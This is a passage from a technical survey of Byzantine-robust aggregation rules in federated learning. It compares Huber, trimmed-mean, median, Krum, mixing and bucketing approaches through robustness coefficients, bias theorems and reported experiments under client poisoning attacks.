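With B = 0 the lower bound on the squared gradient is of order εG², so the error itself is of order √ε·G, while the random-drift model gave an error linear in ε. The cause is the same as for the rare large samples discussed earlier: attackers can pose as an unusual honest group, or hide in the majority while such a group is real. If the group is a share ε of all clients, at a distance D from everyone else, who agree exactly, the honest variance in the second case equals G² when

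D = G(1 − ε)/√(ε(1 − 2ε)),

which is about G/√ε for small ε. The honest mean differs between the two cases by G√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), and any output misses one of them by at least half of this. Squaring that half gives the lower bound for B = 0.

At ε = 0.01, the distant clients are 10G away and the unavoidable error is 0.05G. Light tails rule out such a group. For a single parameter with Gaussian drift of standard deviation G, the lower bound on the error falls to 0.013G.

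"Optimal in ε" therefore refers to two different rates. Zhao and colleagues use it for an error linear in ε, which is the best possible under sub-exponential tails. Wang and colleagues call a rule order-optimal if its squared error is proportional to ε, so the error itself scales as √ε, which is the best possible when only the variance is bounded. The linear rate is much better when attackers are few, but we can rely on it only if we have reason to think that no small group of honest clients differs greatly from the rest.

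### Robustness coefficients

The robustness coefficient κ, already used for federated regression, compares aggregators without any assumption about tails. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced it and requires that, for every set of m vectors and every group S of m − q of them, where q = εm is the number of attackers,

‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the vectors in S from their mean).

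The inequality has to hold for every possible set S of honest clients because the server does not know who is honest. A server that copied the update of a randomly chosen honest client would have κ = 1 on average, so a coefficient of 1 or more is a weak guarantee.

No rule can have a coefficient below ε/(1 − 2ε). If m − q vectors are identical, they may be the honest ones, and the variance would then be zero, so the output has to equal them. If the other q vectors were honest instead, this output misses the honest mean by the full shift G√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) calculated above.

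The table gives this floor and the coefficients that researchers have proved. The trimmed mean removes exactly a share ε from each end.

| Rule | κ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Adaptive Huber (Gaucher and colleagues) | 2ε/(1 − 3ε) | 0.021 | 0.29 | 6.0 | No guarantee |
| Huber or centered clipping (Wang and colleagues) | 4ε/(1 − 2√(ε(1 − ε))) | 0.050 | 1.0 | 14 | 359 |
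| Trimmed mean | 6ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² | 0.062 | 0.84 | 7.9 | 149 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4(1 − ε)²/(1 − 2ε)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 12 | 121 |
| Krum | 6(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 33 |

Two papers from 2026 give different coefficients for the trimmed mean. Wang and colleagues give the formula in the table, in the equivalent form 6ε/(1 − 2ε) · (1 + ε/(1 − 2ε)). Gaucher and colleagues have 6ε/(1 − 2ε) instead of ε/(1 − 2ε) in the last bracket, which raises the coefficient at ε = 0.1 from 0.84 to 1.3. Both papers cite *Fixing by Mixing*, whose proof supports Wang and colleagues' version. Gaucher and colleagues make the same slip for Krum. They also say that the trimmed mean's coefficient stays below 1 only up to about one attacker in 25 clients, but the proven formula gives about one in nine.

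The proof for the trimmed mean takes one coordinate at a time and measures values from the honest mean. As in the earlier proof, the error comes only from the false values that the rule keeps, at most q of them, and the honest values that it drops, at most 2q. Each kept false value lies between dropped honest values on both sides, so it can be paired with a dropped honest value at least as far from the mean. The squares of these values therefore sum to at most twice the sum of squares of all honest values. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the formula. The same bound holds for whole vectors because squared errors and variances both add over coordinates.

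### Rules that do not improve when attackers are few

The coefficients of the trimmed mean and both Huber rules shrink in proportion to ε. Those of the two medians and Krum do not, and an example shows that no better proof could make them do so. Suppose five honest clients report −1, five report +1, and a single attacker also reports +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Both medians and Krum return +1, because six of the eleven reports are +1, so their squared error equals the honest variance. One attacker would have the same effect if a million honest clients were evenly split. In the eleven-client example, the trimmed mean returns 0.11 and the adaptive Huber rule returns 0.09.

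*Fixing by Mixing* uses this arrangement to show that κ is at least 1 for these three rules when the number of honest clients is even, and at least 1/3 in every case. The worst case for a median is when the honest clients form two equal groups. If the clients were identical and had plenty of data, the honest reports would cluster around one value, and a single attacker could hardly move the median.

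The ranking of the rules changes as ε approaches one half. The lower bound and Krum's coefficient grow like 1/(1 − 2ε), while the formulas for the trimmed mean, the medians and the Huber rule of Wang and colleagues grow like 1/(1 − 2ε)². Krum therefore has the smallest proven coefficient at ε = 0.45. But that coefficient is 33, which only guarantees that the output is at most about six times as far from the honest clients' mean as a typical honest client is. Such a loose guarantee is of little practical use.

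The adaptive Huber rule has the smallest coefficient in the table up to about ε = 0.31, but its formula becomes infinite at one third. This limit arises because the proof requires 2q/(m − q) to be below 1, and the rule itself does not necessarily fail beyond it. For example, if six honest clients report 0 and four attackers report 100, a step from 1 still moves the estimate a third of the way towards 0.

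### What each Huber result assumes about the threshold

Zhao and colleagues fix the threshold T in advance, and a Huber aggregator with a fixed threshold has no finite robustness coefficient κ. If eight honest clients all report 0 and two attackers report 100, the honest clients' variance is zero, so a finite κ would require an output of 0, but the Huber aggregate is T/4. Their guarantee depends on a bound on the honest clients' distances, which the server must know before it sets T.

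The adaptive rule of Gaucher and colleagues needs only an upper bound on q. As shown earlier, its error after each step is at most the sum of 2q honest distances divided by m − q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error after a step is at most 2q/(m − q) times the sum of the squared error before the step and the honest variance. Applying this bound over many steps gives κ = 2ε/(1 − 3ε).

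The same sum also shows that if every honest vector lies within r of the honest mean, the error settles at no more than 2εr/(1 − 3ε), which is roughly linear in ε when ε is small. When tails are light, r is only moderately larger than the typical distance, so this rule achieves the linear rate there and the √ε rate otherwise, with the same settings. The trimmed mean does the same, since Yin and colleagues proved a linear rate for it with identical clients.

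The threshold of Wang and colleagues depends on ε and on the honest mean and variance. When attackers are few, it is about G/√ε, which is large enough to give full weight to the kind of honest group that produces the lower bound. But each attacker can then also pull with a force of about G/√ε, so the attackers together can shift the output by about √ε·G even if the honest drift is Gaussian.

| Huber rule | What the server has to know | Error, only variance bounded | Error, honest updates within r of their mean |
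|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed T (Zhao and colleagues) | Scale of the honest spread | No bound in terms of κ | Order εT, for T a few times r |
| 2q-th largest distance (Gaucher and colleagues) | Upper bound on q | Order √ε·G | Order εr |
| Variance-based (Wang and colleagues) | ε, honest mean and variance | Order √ε·G | Order √ε·G |

The coefficient of 1.0 at ε = 0.1 for the variance-based rule is probably pessimistic. Wang and colleagues state the same coefficient and threshold for their rule, which ignores distant updates. Their coefficient includes a factor of four because they stop the iteration once the error from the starting point has shrunk to the size of the limiting error. Running more iterations would lower the coefficient towards 0.25. If the Huber bound contains the same factor, the two Huber results nearly agree at this fraction of attacked clients.

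The coefficient does not hold for every estimate of the honest mean and variance. In the eleven-client example, six reports equal +1, so the median is +1 and the median absolute deviation is 0. A server that starts from the median and uses these estimates gets a threshold of 0 and never moves from +1. Its squared error equals the honest variance, but the formula allows only 0.86 times that variance at ε = 1/11. With the true mean and variance, the threshold would be above 3 and the output would be 0.09.

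### From the coefficient to the trained model

A coefficient bounds the error of a single aggregation. To extend it to training, Allouah and colleagues use the fact that, with a learning rate of 1/L on an L-smooth loss, each round satisfies

‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ ‖g(wₜ) − ∇F(wₜ)‖² + 2L(F(wₜ) − F(wₜ₊₁)).

By the definitions of κ and of bounded heterogeneity, the first term on the right is at most κ(G² + B²‖∇F(wₜ)‖²). Moving the part with B² to the left and averaging over t rounds gives, if κB² < 1,

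average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(F(w₀) − min F)/((1 − κB²)t).

The second term vanishes as training continues. A rule whose κ equalled the floor ε/(1 − 2ε) would satisfy κB² < 1 exactly when ε is below 1/(2 + B²), and its remaining error would be four times the lower bound. The lower bound and the breakdown point are therefore close to the best possible. None of the rules in the table reaches the floor, so their guarantees stop holding at a smaller attacked fraction. The next table shows the fraction below which κB² < 1 holds.

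| B² | Limit for any algorithm | Adaptive Huber | Trimmed mean | Huber, variance-based threshold | Medians and Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 10% | None |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 6.7% | 6.4% | None |
| 8 | 10% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | None |

When B² is at least 1, this theorem gives no guarantee for the medians or Krum, even against a single attacker. The condition κB² < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so these rules may still work on a particular problem.

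Attackers can also slow training down. For strongly convex losses, the factor 1 − κB² multiplies the rate at which the error shrinks. With the adaptive Huber rule, ε = 0.1 and B² = 2, this factor is 0.43, so under the guarantee training may take about 2.3 times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues observed slower training under attack in a regression experiment, but they leave open whether this slowdown is unavoidable for every robust method.

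### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a correction for rules whose coefficients do not shrink with ε. The server replaces each vector with the average of its m − q nearest vectors, including itself, then applies the median, Krum or another rule to the m averages.

In the eleven-client example, the ten vectors nearest to a report of +1 are the six reports of +1 and four reports of −1, which average 0.2. The ten nearest to a report of −1 are five reports of each value, which average 0. The median is therefore 0.2 after mixing, compared with 1 before.

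Mixing works because the m − q nearest neighbours of an honest vector differ from the m − q honest vectors in at most q places. Any false vector among the neighbours also has to be fairly close, or an honest one would have taken its place. After mixing, the variance of the honest clients' vectors plus the squared shift of their mean is therefore at most 8q/(m − q) times the original variance. A rule with coefficient κ then has a new coefficient of at most

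8ε/(1 − ε) · (κ + 1).

Mixing lowers the geometric median's coefficient from 4.1 to 0.41 at ε = 0.01, but raises it slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, at ε = 0.1. Wang and colleagues note that the bound improves only if ε is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is never more than one ninth. For the trimmed mean, mixing worsens the bound at every attacked fraction, although *Fixing by Mixing* reports that mixing improved the trimmed mean in experiments. Gaucher and colleagues list a variant of mixing that halves the factor of 8, which would lower the geometric median's coefficient at ε = 0.1 to 2.7.

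Mixing needs an estimate of q. It also needs the distance between every pair of updates, so it takes about as long as Krum. Like other rules that compare updates, it conflicts with secure aggregation. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) resolves this conflict with secret sharing, in which each client splits its update into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. The server learns the distances between updates, the distances between their mixtures and the final aggregate, but no single update. The protocol requires more than three times as many clients as attackers, and each client's communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

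### Bucketing

*Bucketing*, proposed by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, is an older and simpler fix than nearest-neighbour mixing. In each round the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. With s = 2, the average of two randomly chosen honest updates has about half the variance of one update, so the honest averages lie closer together.

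As with the geometric median of means, one attacker can spoil a whole bucket, so a fraction ε of attacked clients can spoil a fraction sε of the bucket vectors. With s = 2, a rule that tolerates up to one half of its input vectors being spoiled tolerates only up to one quarter of clients being attacked.

This worst case is common. With 20 clients, five attackers and buckets of two, the attackers all land in different buckets in about 52% of rounds. They then corrupt half of the ten bucket averages and can move the median as far as they like. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 20 clients, rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, while the same rules withstood at least six without it.

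The bucket size s must stay below 1/(2ε) to keep clean buckets in the majority in every round. At ε = 0.05 the server can use buckets of up to nine updates, but at ε ≥ 0.25 it cannot safely combine even two. Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids this problem because it keeps all m vectors, and the attackers still control only q of them.

The variance reduction also holds only on average over the random shuffles. In an unlucky round, each bucket may contain similar updates, so averaging them changes almost nothing. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that attackers can do the most damage in such rounds, whereas the bound for mixing holds in every round.

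## Experiments, and the bias that large outliers leave

At least four studies have tested the Huber aggregator under attack, and its rank has ranged from best to worst. Zhao and colleagues found that it did best overall when the clients' data were alike. When Wang and colleagues gave the clients different data, the aggregator was the best or nearly the best rule against four attacks but failed against two others, in one case producing a digit classifier no better than guessing.

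### Five hundred clients with similar data

Zhao and colleagues ran two main tests, both with 500 clients and i.i.d. data. The first was the 50-parameter regression from earlier sections, with T = 1 and 200 rounds. In the second, the clients trained a small neural network on MNIST, with 120 images each and T = 0.2. They gave Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median of means the exact number of attackers, which the Huber aggregator did not need.

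Zhao and colleagues used four attacks. In the simplest, the attackers reverse the signs of their gradients. In the attack on Krum, they all send the same vector, which points away from the true gradient but is close enough to the honest updates for Krum to select it. In the attack on the trimmed mean, they send the most extreme value of any client in each coordinate, on the side that opposes progress. In the attack on Zhao and colleagues' own rule, each attacker shifts its gradient by a length T, also against progress.

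At ε = 0.2, the Huber aggregator withstood all four attacks in both tests, while Krum failed against the attack aimed at it. In the regression, the trimmed mean and the geometric median of means did much worse than Huber against the trimmed-mean attack. The median held up but was generally less accurate than Huber. On MNIST, the median and the trimmed mean did only slightly worse than Huber.

At ε = 0.4, tested only on MNIST, the Huber aggregator still did well. Both coordinate-wise rules lost much more accuracy under the attacks aimed at the trimmed mean and at Huber, and the trimmed mean lost the most. Zhao and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, in which the trimmed mean's error contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε).

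A simpler explanation is that when all the attackers are on one side, the trimmed mean removes them together with equally many honest values from the other side. With 200 attackers among 500 clients, only the third of the 300 honest values closest to the attackers remains. The table shows how far such attackers shift each rule's output per coordinate, in standard deviations of the honest values. It assumes that honest values are normally distributed with the same spread in each of many coordinates, and that T is no larger than the typical distance of an honest update from the mean.

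| ε | Huber aggregator | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.09 |

The Huber column equals ε/√(1 − 2ε), the same expression as in the main theorem. The ranking matches the experiments, but the trimmed mean's shift does not diverge as ε/(1 − 2ε) does. It grows 2.6-fold between the two rows, while ε/(1 − 2ε) grows sixfold.

The geometric median of means degraded less at ε = 0.4 than the coordinate-wise rules did, probably because of the number of batches. With 2q + 1 randomly filled batches, 100 attackers spoil about 42% of them and 200 spoil about 46%, so the second case is not much worse than the first.

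The trimmed-mean attack was stronger against the Huber aggregator than the attack designed against it. In the regression, an attacker's own gradient already lies about 1.6 from the true one in a random direction, so after the designed attack shifts it by a length of 1, only about half of its pull opposes progress. Near the optimum, 100 such attackers move the aggregate by about 0.18. The trimmed-mean attack places every false vector at the same point, about 4.8 from the true gradient, so nearly all of the attackers' pull acts in the same direction and moves the aggregate by about 0.41. Longer vectors would not have moved it noticeably further, so these tests exposed the rule to almost the largest pull that attackers can exert at that threshold.

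What they mostly lacked was variety in the clients' data. The only non-i.i.d. test was the synthetic regression with random, symmetric drift.

### Twenty clients with partly sorted data

Wang and colleagues divided MNIST among 20 clients. They distributed half of the images at random and the other half sorted by digit, so two clients shared the sorted images of each digit. The clients trained a convolutional network for 1,500 rounds and sent running averages of their gradients.

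The table gives the average test accuracy, in percent, with five attackers. The *a little is enough* attack moves each coordinate by an amount within the spread of the honest updates. In *bit-flipping*, attackers reverse the signs of their updates, and in *inner-product manipulation* they send a negative multiple of the honest mean. *Mimic* attackers copy an honest client.

| Rule | Random noise | A little is enough | Bit-flipping | Inner-product | False labels | Mimic |
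|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber aggregator | 96.7 | 95.9 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| Geometric median | 96.5 | 93.4 | 21.6 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 88.1 | 95.0 | 93.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.3 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 87.9 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Krum | 95.8 | 93.3 | 12.6 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 88.3 |
| Truncated-quadratic | 96.2 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 |

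The last row is the rule that Wang and colleagues propose, which gives no weight to distant updates. Among these six rules, Huber has the highest accuracy in four columns and the lowest in the other two. Its accuracy under bit-flipping was 9.8% in every run, which suggests that the model predicted the same class for every image.

The geometric median also failed under bit-flipping. Since it is the limit of the Huber aggregator as the threshold T approaches zero, lowering T alone would probably not have prevented the Huber rule's failure. But Wang and colleagues limited both rules to ten iterations, so either may have stopped before converging.

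The coordinate-wise rules did well against both damaging attacks with five attackers, but not in harder settings. With seven attackers, the trimmed mean fell to 31.7% under bit-flipping, and the median fell to 57.8% under the inner-product attack. With six attackers and 70% of the images sorted, the inner-product attack reduced the median to 9.2% and the trimmed mean to 15.5%. In that case, Huber scored 82.3% and the truncated-quadratic rule 95.8%.

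Results also differed between data sets. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues used 25 clients and sorted 40% of the images. With two, three and four bit-flipping attackers, Huber's accuracy fell only to 66.9%, 63.6% and 59.8%, while the truncated-quadratic rule reached 67.4%, 67.7% and 68.4%. The attacked fraction, 8% to 16%, was lower than on MNIST, which may account for much of the difference between the data sets. The inner-product attack remained severe on CIFAR-10.

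### Why distant attackers leave a bias

These failures occur because attackers beyond the threshold keep pulling on the aggregate with force T, however implausible their updates are. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the Huber loss growing with the size of an outlier. The loss does grow, but attackers already beyond the threshold gain no more influence by moving further out.

The paper's bias theorem gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose every false update lies beyond the threshold and every honest one lies within it. Let g be the aggregate and, as before, let x̄ and V be the mean and variance of the honest updates. Let c be the length of the average of the unit vectors that point from g to the false updates. The value of c ranges from 0, when these vectors cancel, to 1, when they all point in the same direction.

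The attackers' total force is εmcT, so the balance of forces used earlier gives

‖g − x̄‖ = εcT/(1 − ε).

Substituting the variance-based threshold of Wang and colleagues, T² = ((1 − ε)/ε)(‖g − x̄‖² + V), and solving for the distance gives the theorem:

‖g − x̄‖² = εc²V/(1 − (1 + c²)ε).

The bias disappears if the honest clients all agree, since V is then zero. Otherwise even a small group of attackers leaves some bias, which grows with ε and with the differences between honest clients.

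When c = 1, the squared bias is εV/(1 − 2ε). The lower bound on the robustness coefficient implies that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The Huber aggregator's weakness is that attackers can cause this error with vectors so extreme that a server could easily recognise them as false.

The bias's effect on training depends on the size of the honest mean. In the inner-product attack, the false updates point directly against x̄, so the aggregate points the wrong way once the bias exceeds ‖x̄‖. This happens when V is more than twice ‖x̄‖² for five attackers among 20 clients, and more than 10.5 times ‖x̄‖² for two among 25. Sorting images by label increases V. The model may never learn if V is too large when training starts, but if ‖x̄‖ is large at first, the model can improve until ‖x̄‖ has shrunk to the size of the bias.

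The alignment c helps explain why Huber aggregation was robust to random noise. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so five of them give c ≈ 0.45 and a squared bias of 0.07V instead of 0.5V. Their combined pull also changes direction each round, so much of its effect averages out.

Wang and colleagues add that the bias accumulates over rounds. For strongly convex losses, the bound of 2Δ/μ limits this accumulation. The bound does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are generally not strongly convex, and a bias that always opposes the gradient can keep the model from ever reaching a good region.

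### An accuracy that rises with the number of attackers

In Wang and colleagues' detailed MNIST results under the inner-product attack, Huber's accuracy rose with the number of attackers, from 32.3% with five to 80.2% with six and 81.5% with seven. Their summary instead describes a decline, which is what the bias theorem predicts. The five-attacker figure is unreliable, because its standard deviation of 47 points means that some runs succeeded and others failed completely. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations were below three points, and accuracy still rose.

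| Attackers among 25 clients | Length of a false vector, relative to the honest mean | Predicted bias, in units of √V | Huber | Coordinate-wise median | Truncated-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.5 | 0.31 | 11.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 22 | 0.40 | 35.8% | 56.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 0.49 | 42.2% | 51.2% | 68.2% |

The second column shows that the experiment changed two things at once. Wang and colleagues made each false vector 3(1 − ε)/ε times as long as the honest mean, so fewer attackers sent longer vectors. With this choice, the plain average of all updates is always −2(1 − ε) times the honest mean. (As printed, their formula contains two minus signs that cancel, which would make the false vectors point the right way. The figures here assume that they meant the reversed direction, as the attack's name implies.)

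The changing length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a converged Huber aggregator is insensitive to the length of vectors beyond its threshold, and the medians and the trimmed mean all became less accurate as the number of attackers grew.

The variance-based threshold grows as ε shrinks, but not by enough to explain the rise. At the honest mean it is 3.4√V for two attackers and 2.3√V for four, so each of the two pulls about 1.5 times as hard as each of the four. Their total pull is still smaller because there are half as many of them. For the bias to fall as the number of attackers rises from two to four, the threshold would have to shrink by a factor of more than 2.2.

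It is also unclear whether Huber used this formula in the tests. The description of the training settings gives its number of iterations but no threshold. Wang and colleagues write in their theory section that Huber needs the number of attackers, but they omit Huber when they list the tested rules that need an estimate of that number. With a fixed threshold, the predicted bias would rise even faster with ε. One guess is that the threshold in the tests fell more steeply than the formula gives, and another is that ten iterations were too few when the false vectors were very long. Repeating the test with false vectors of constant length would at least separate the effect of their number from that of their length.

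### Ignoring distant updates

The *truncated-quadratic loss* removes the constant pull. It equals the Huber loss up to the threshold and is flat beyond it:

φ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ T, and φ(u) = T²/2 if |u| > T.

At each step, the server ignores updates further than T from its current estimate. It then adds up the differences between the remaining updates and the estimate, divides the sum by m, and moves the estimate by the result. In the ten-client example, with both attackers at 100 and T = 0.5, this gives exactly 1.0 if the server starts near the honest reports, while the Huber aggregate is 1.13.

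The starting point matters because the loss is not convex. If the server starts from the overall mean of 20.8, no report lies within 0.5 of it and the estimate never moves. If the server starts at 100, the estimate stays there, at the value the two attackers reported. The Huber objective is convex, so it does not have this problem.

Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by widening the threshold when the estimate is far from the honest mean. In their two-dimensional illustration, ten honest clients lie around the origin and nine attackers lie near (10, 10). The mean of all 19 is about 6.7 from the honest mean and 7.4 from the attackers. Given the true honest mean and variance, their formula gives a threshold of about 7.2 at that point, so the server keeps most of the honest updates and drops the attackers'. The margin is small, and in practice the server can only estimate the honest mean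 and variance.

Truncation also discards unusual honest updates. In the earlier example, where 2% of honest clients report 10 and the rest report 0, the Huber aggregator with T = 1 reduces the small group's influence to a tenth, and the truncated rule, started at the median, removes it entirely.

Attackers can exploit this by keeping their reports close to the estimate. Suppose that both attackers in the ten-client example report 1.55 and the server starts at the median of 1.05 with T = 0.5. At first every report counts, and the estimate moves to 1.11. The honest report of 0.6 is now more than 0.5 away, so it is dropped and the estimate rises to 1.17. The Huber aggregate of the same reports is 1.11, because the report of 0.6 still pulls the estimate down.

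The MNIST results are consistent with this. Against the subtle attack, Huber scored 95.9%, 95.1% and 94.3% with five, six and seven attackers, while the truncated-quadratic rule scored 95.0%, 93.4% and 91.5%. Huber was also one to two percentage points more accurate against mimic attackers. These differences are small compared with the collapse that truncation prevented under bit-flipping, so truncation was clearly worthwhile on these data.

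Wang and colleagues prove the same robustness coefficient for both rules, so their worst-case theory does not favour truncation. Its advantage is that obviously false vectors no longer affect the server's aggregate, so an attacker has to stay within the threshold to have any influence.

Wang and colleagues also combined all six attacks in the CIFAR-10 test, with one or two attackers using each, so that six or twelve of the 25 clients were attackers. The truncated-quadratic rule was much more accurate than the others in both cases, although every rule became less accurate with twelve attackers. This mixture may be more realistic than a single attack, but attackers who use different methods are also less coordinated than attackers who all send the same vector.

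### Results from two other benchmarks

Two further studies compared their own aggregation rules with the Huber aggregator. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) propose a server that learns a weight for each client during training. Their experiments used 200 clients. They sent each training image with probability q to a group of clients reserved for its class, so clients' data differ more as q increases.

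The table gives their test accuracies in percent on CIFAR-100 for q = 0.9, with attackers that sent inverted gradients. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs, so a random guess is right 1% of the time.

| Rule | 10% attackers | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber aggregator | 29.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 31.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centered clipping | 27.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
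| Coordinate-wise median | 22.6 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 11.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.0 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 12.9 |
| Learned weights | 30.5 | 27.5 | 21.5 | 18.4 |

With up to 20% attackers, Huber was more accurate than both coordinate-wise rules and close in accuracy to the learned weights. Above 20%, it failed completely, while the coordinate-wise rules declined gradually. With q = 0.6, the same pattern appeared at a higher fraction of attackers. Huber reached 29.9% accuracy with 30% attackers and fell to chance with 40%, where the median and the trimmed mean still scored about 21%.

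A bias opposed to the gradient would produce this pattern. The model keeps learning until the bias exceeds the honest gradient, and then it moves in the wrong direction. When the clients' data are more similar, the honest gradients are less spread out, so it takes more attackers to reach that point.

The ranking reversed under a backdoor attack, in which attackers try to teach the model a hidden response to a chosen trigger. With q = 0.9 and 40% attackers, Huber scored 20.6% on ordinary test images, while the median and the trimmed mean both scored 2.1%. Plain averaging did slightly better than Huber, at about 24%. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary images, so they do not show whether the backdoor worked. When attackers instead trained on false labels, with q = 0.6, Huber's accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of both coordinate-wise rules at every attacked fraction.

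*FedSECA* uses a much smaller federation, with two attackers among five, six or seven clients, depending on the data set. It reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The Huber aggregator used T = 0.2 and up to 100 iterations. Its average F1 over seven attacks and a run without attackers was 0.51 on CIFAR-10, second to the paper's own method, at 0.78. On skin-cancer images split by hospital, it scored 0.51 against 0.52 for that method.

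Results differ widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. On CIFAR-10, Huber scored 0.89 without attackers and 0.77 when the attackers sent ten times the honest mean. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and centered clipping all scored 0.02 against that attack. The attackers' vectors are large but point in the right direction, so they do little harm once their influence is capped.

Huber scored only 0.04 against an attack that pushes every parameter by about 0.1 in the wrong direction. For a network with 11.2 million parameters, this gives a false vector with a length of about 335, more than a thousand times the threshold. Two of the five clients were attackers, and the honest clients' pulls could not offset theirs. Together, the two results suggest that the direction of distant updates affects a Huber aggregator more than their length does.

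*FedSECA* reports a score of 0.14 for Huber on CIFAR-10 under the subtle attack, whereas Wang and colleagues found it to be one of the best rules against this attack on MNIST. The fraction of attacked clients may explain the difference. The expression ε/√(1 − 2ε), where ε is that fraction, gives a shift of 0.35 standard deviations per coordinate at 25% attackers but 0.89 at 40%. At 40%, a subtle update one standard deviation from the mean is therefore almost as harmful as a very distant one. With only three honest clients, this calculation is a rough guide.

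*FedSECA* also measured running time on a CPU. For 256 clients and 11.2 million parameters, one Huber aggregation took 36 seconds, compared with 49 for the geometric median, 219 for the trimmed mean and 1,607 for Krum. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of clients, as the theory predicts.

### Where the four studies differ

In each of the four studies, the rule the study introduced did best overall. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, and they choose the attacks, though this does not mean that any result is wrong. The set-ups also differ in several ways at once.

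| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Parsa and colleagues | *FedSECA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 500 | 20 or 25 | 200 | 5 to 7 |
| Attacked fraction | 20% or 40% | 8% to 48% | 10% to 40% | 29% to 40% |
| Clients' data | Mostly i.i.d. | Partly sorted by label | Skewed by label | Skewed by label, region or hospital |
| Attacks that made Huber fail | None | Bit-flipping, inner-product | Inverted gradients | Three of seven on CIFAR-10 |

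The number of clients by itself probably matters little. Parsa and colleagues had 200, ten times as many as Wang and colleagues on MNIST, and still saw Huber collapse. A high attacked fraction alone is also not enough to make Huber fail, since it withstood 40% attackers in the i.i.d. test. Huber failed when clients' data differed, which fits the bias theorem. With i.i.d. data, a low threshold can cover most honest updates and leaves the attackers little influence.

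The threshold may matter as much as the data. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1 for the regression and 0.2 for MNIST. *FedSECA* used 0.2 for three networks, two of them pretrained on other images, although the spread of honest updates must have varied between networks.

The poor result of centered clipping in *FedSECA* shows how much the threshold and the number of iterations can affect performance. Centered clipping and the Huber aggregator agree if they share a threshold and run to convergence, but *FedSECA* ran centered clipping for only three iterations, with a radius 500 times Huber's threshold (100). Against attackers who sent ten times the honest mean, centered clipping scored 0.02, while the Huber aggregator scored 0.77.
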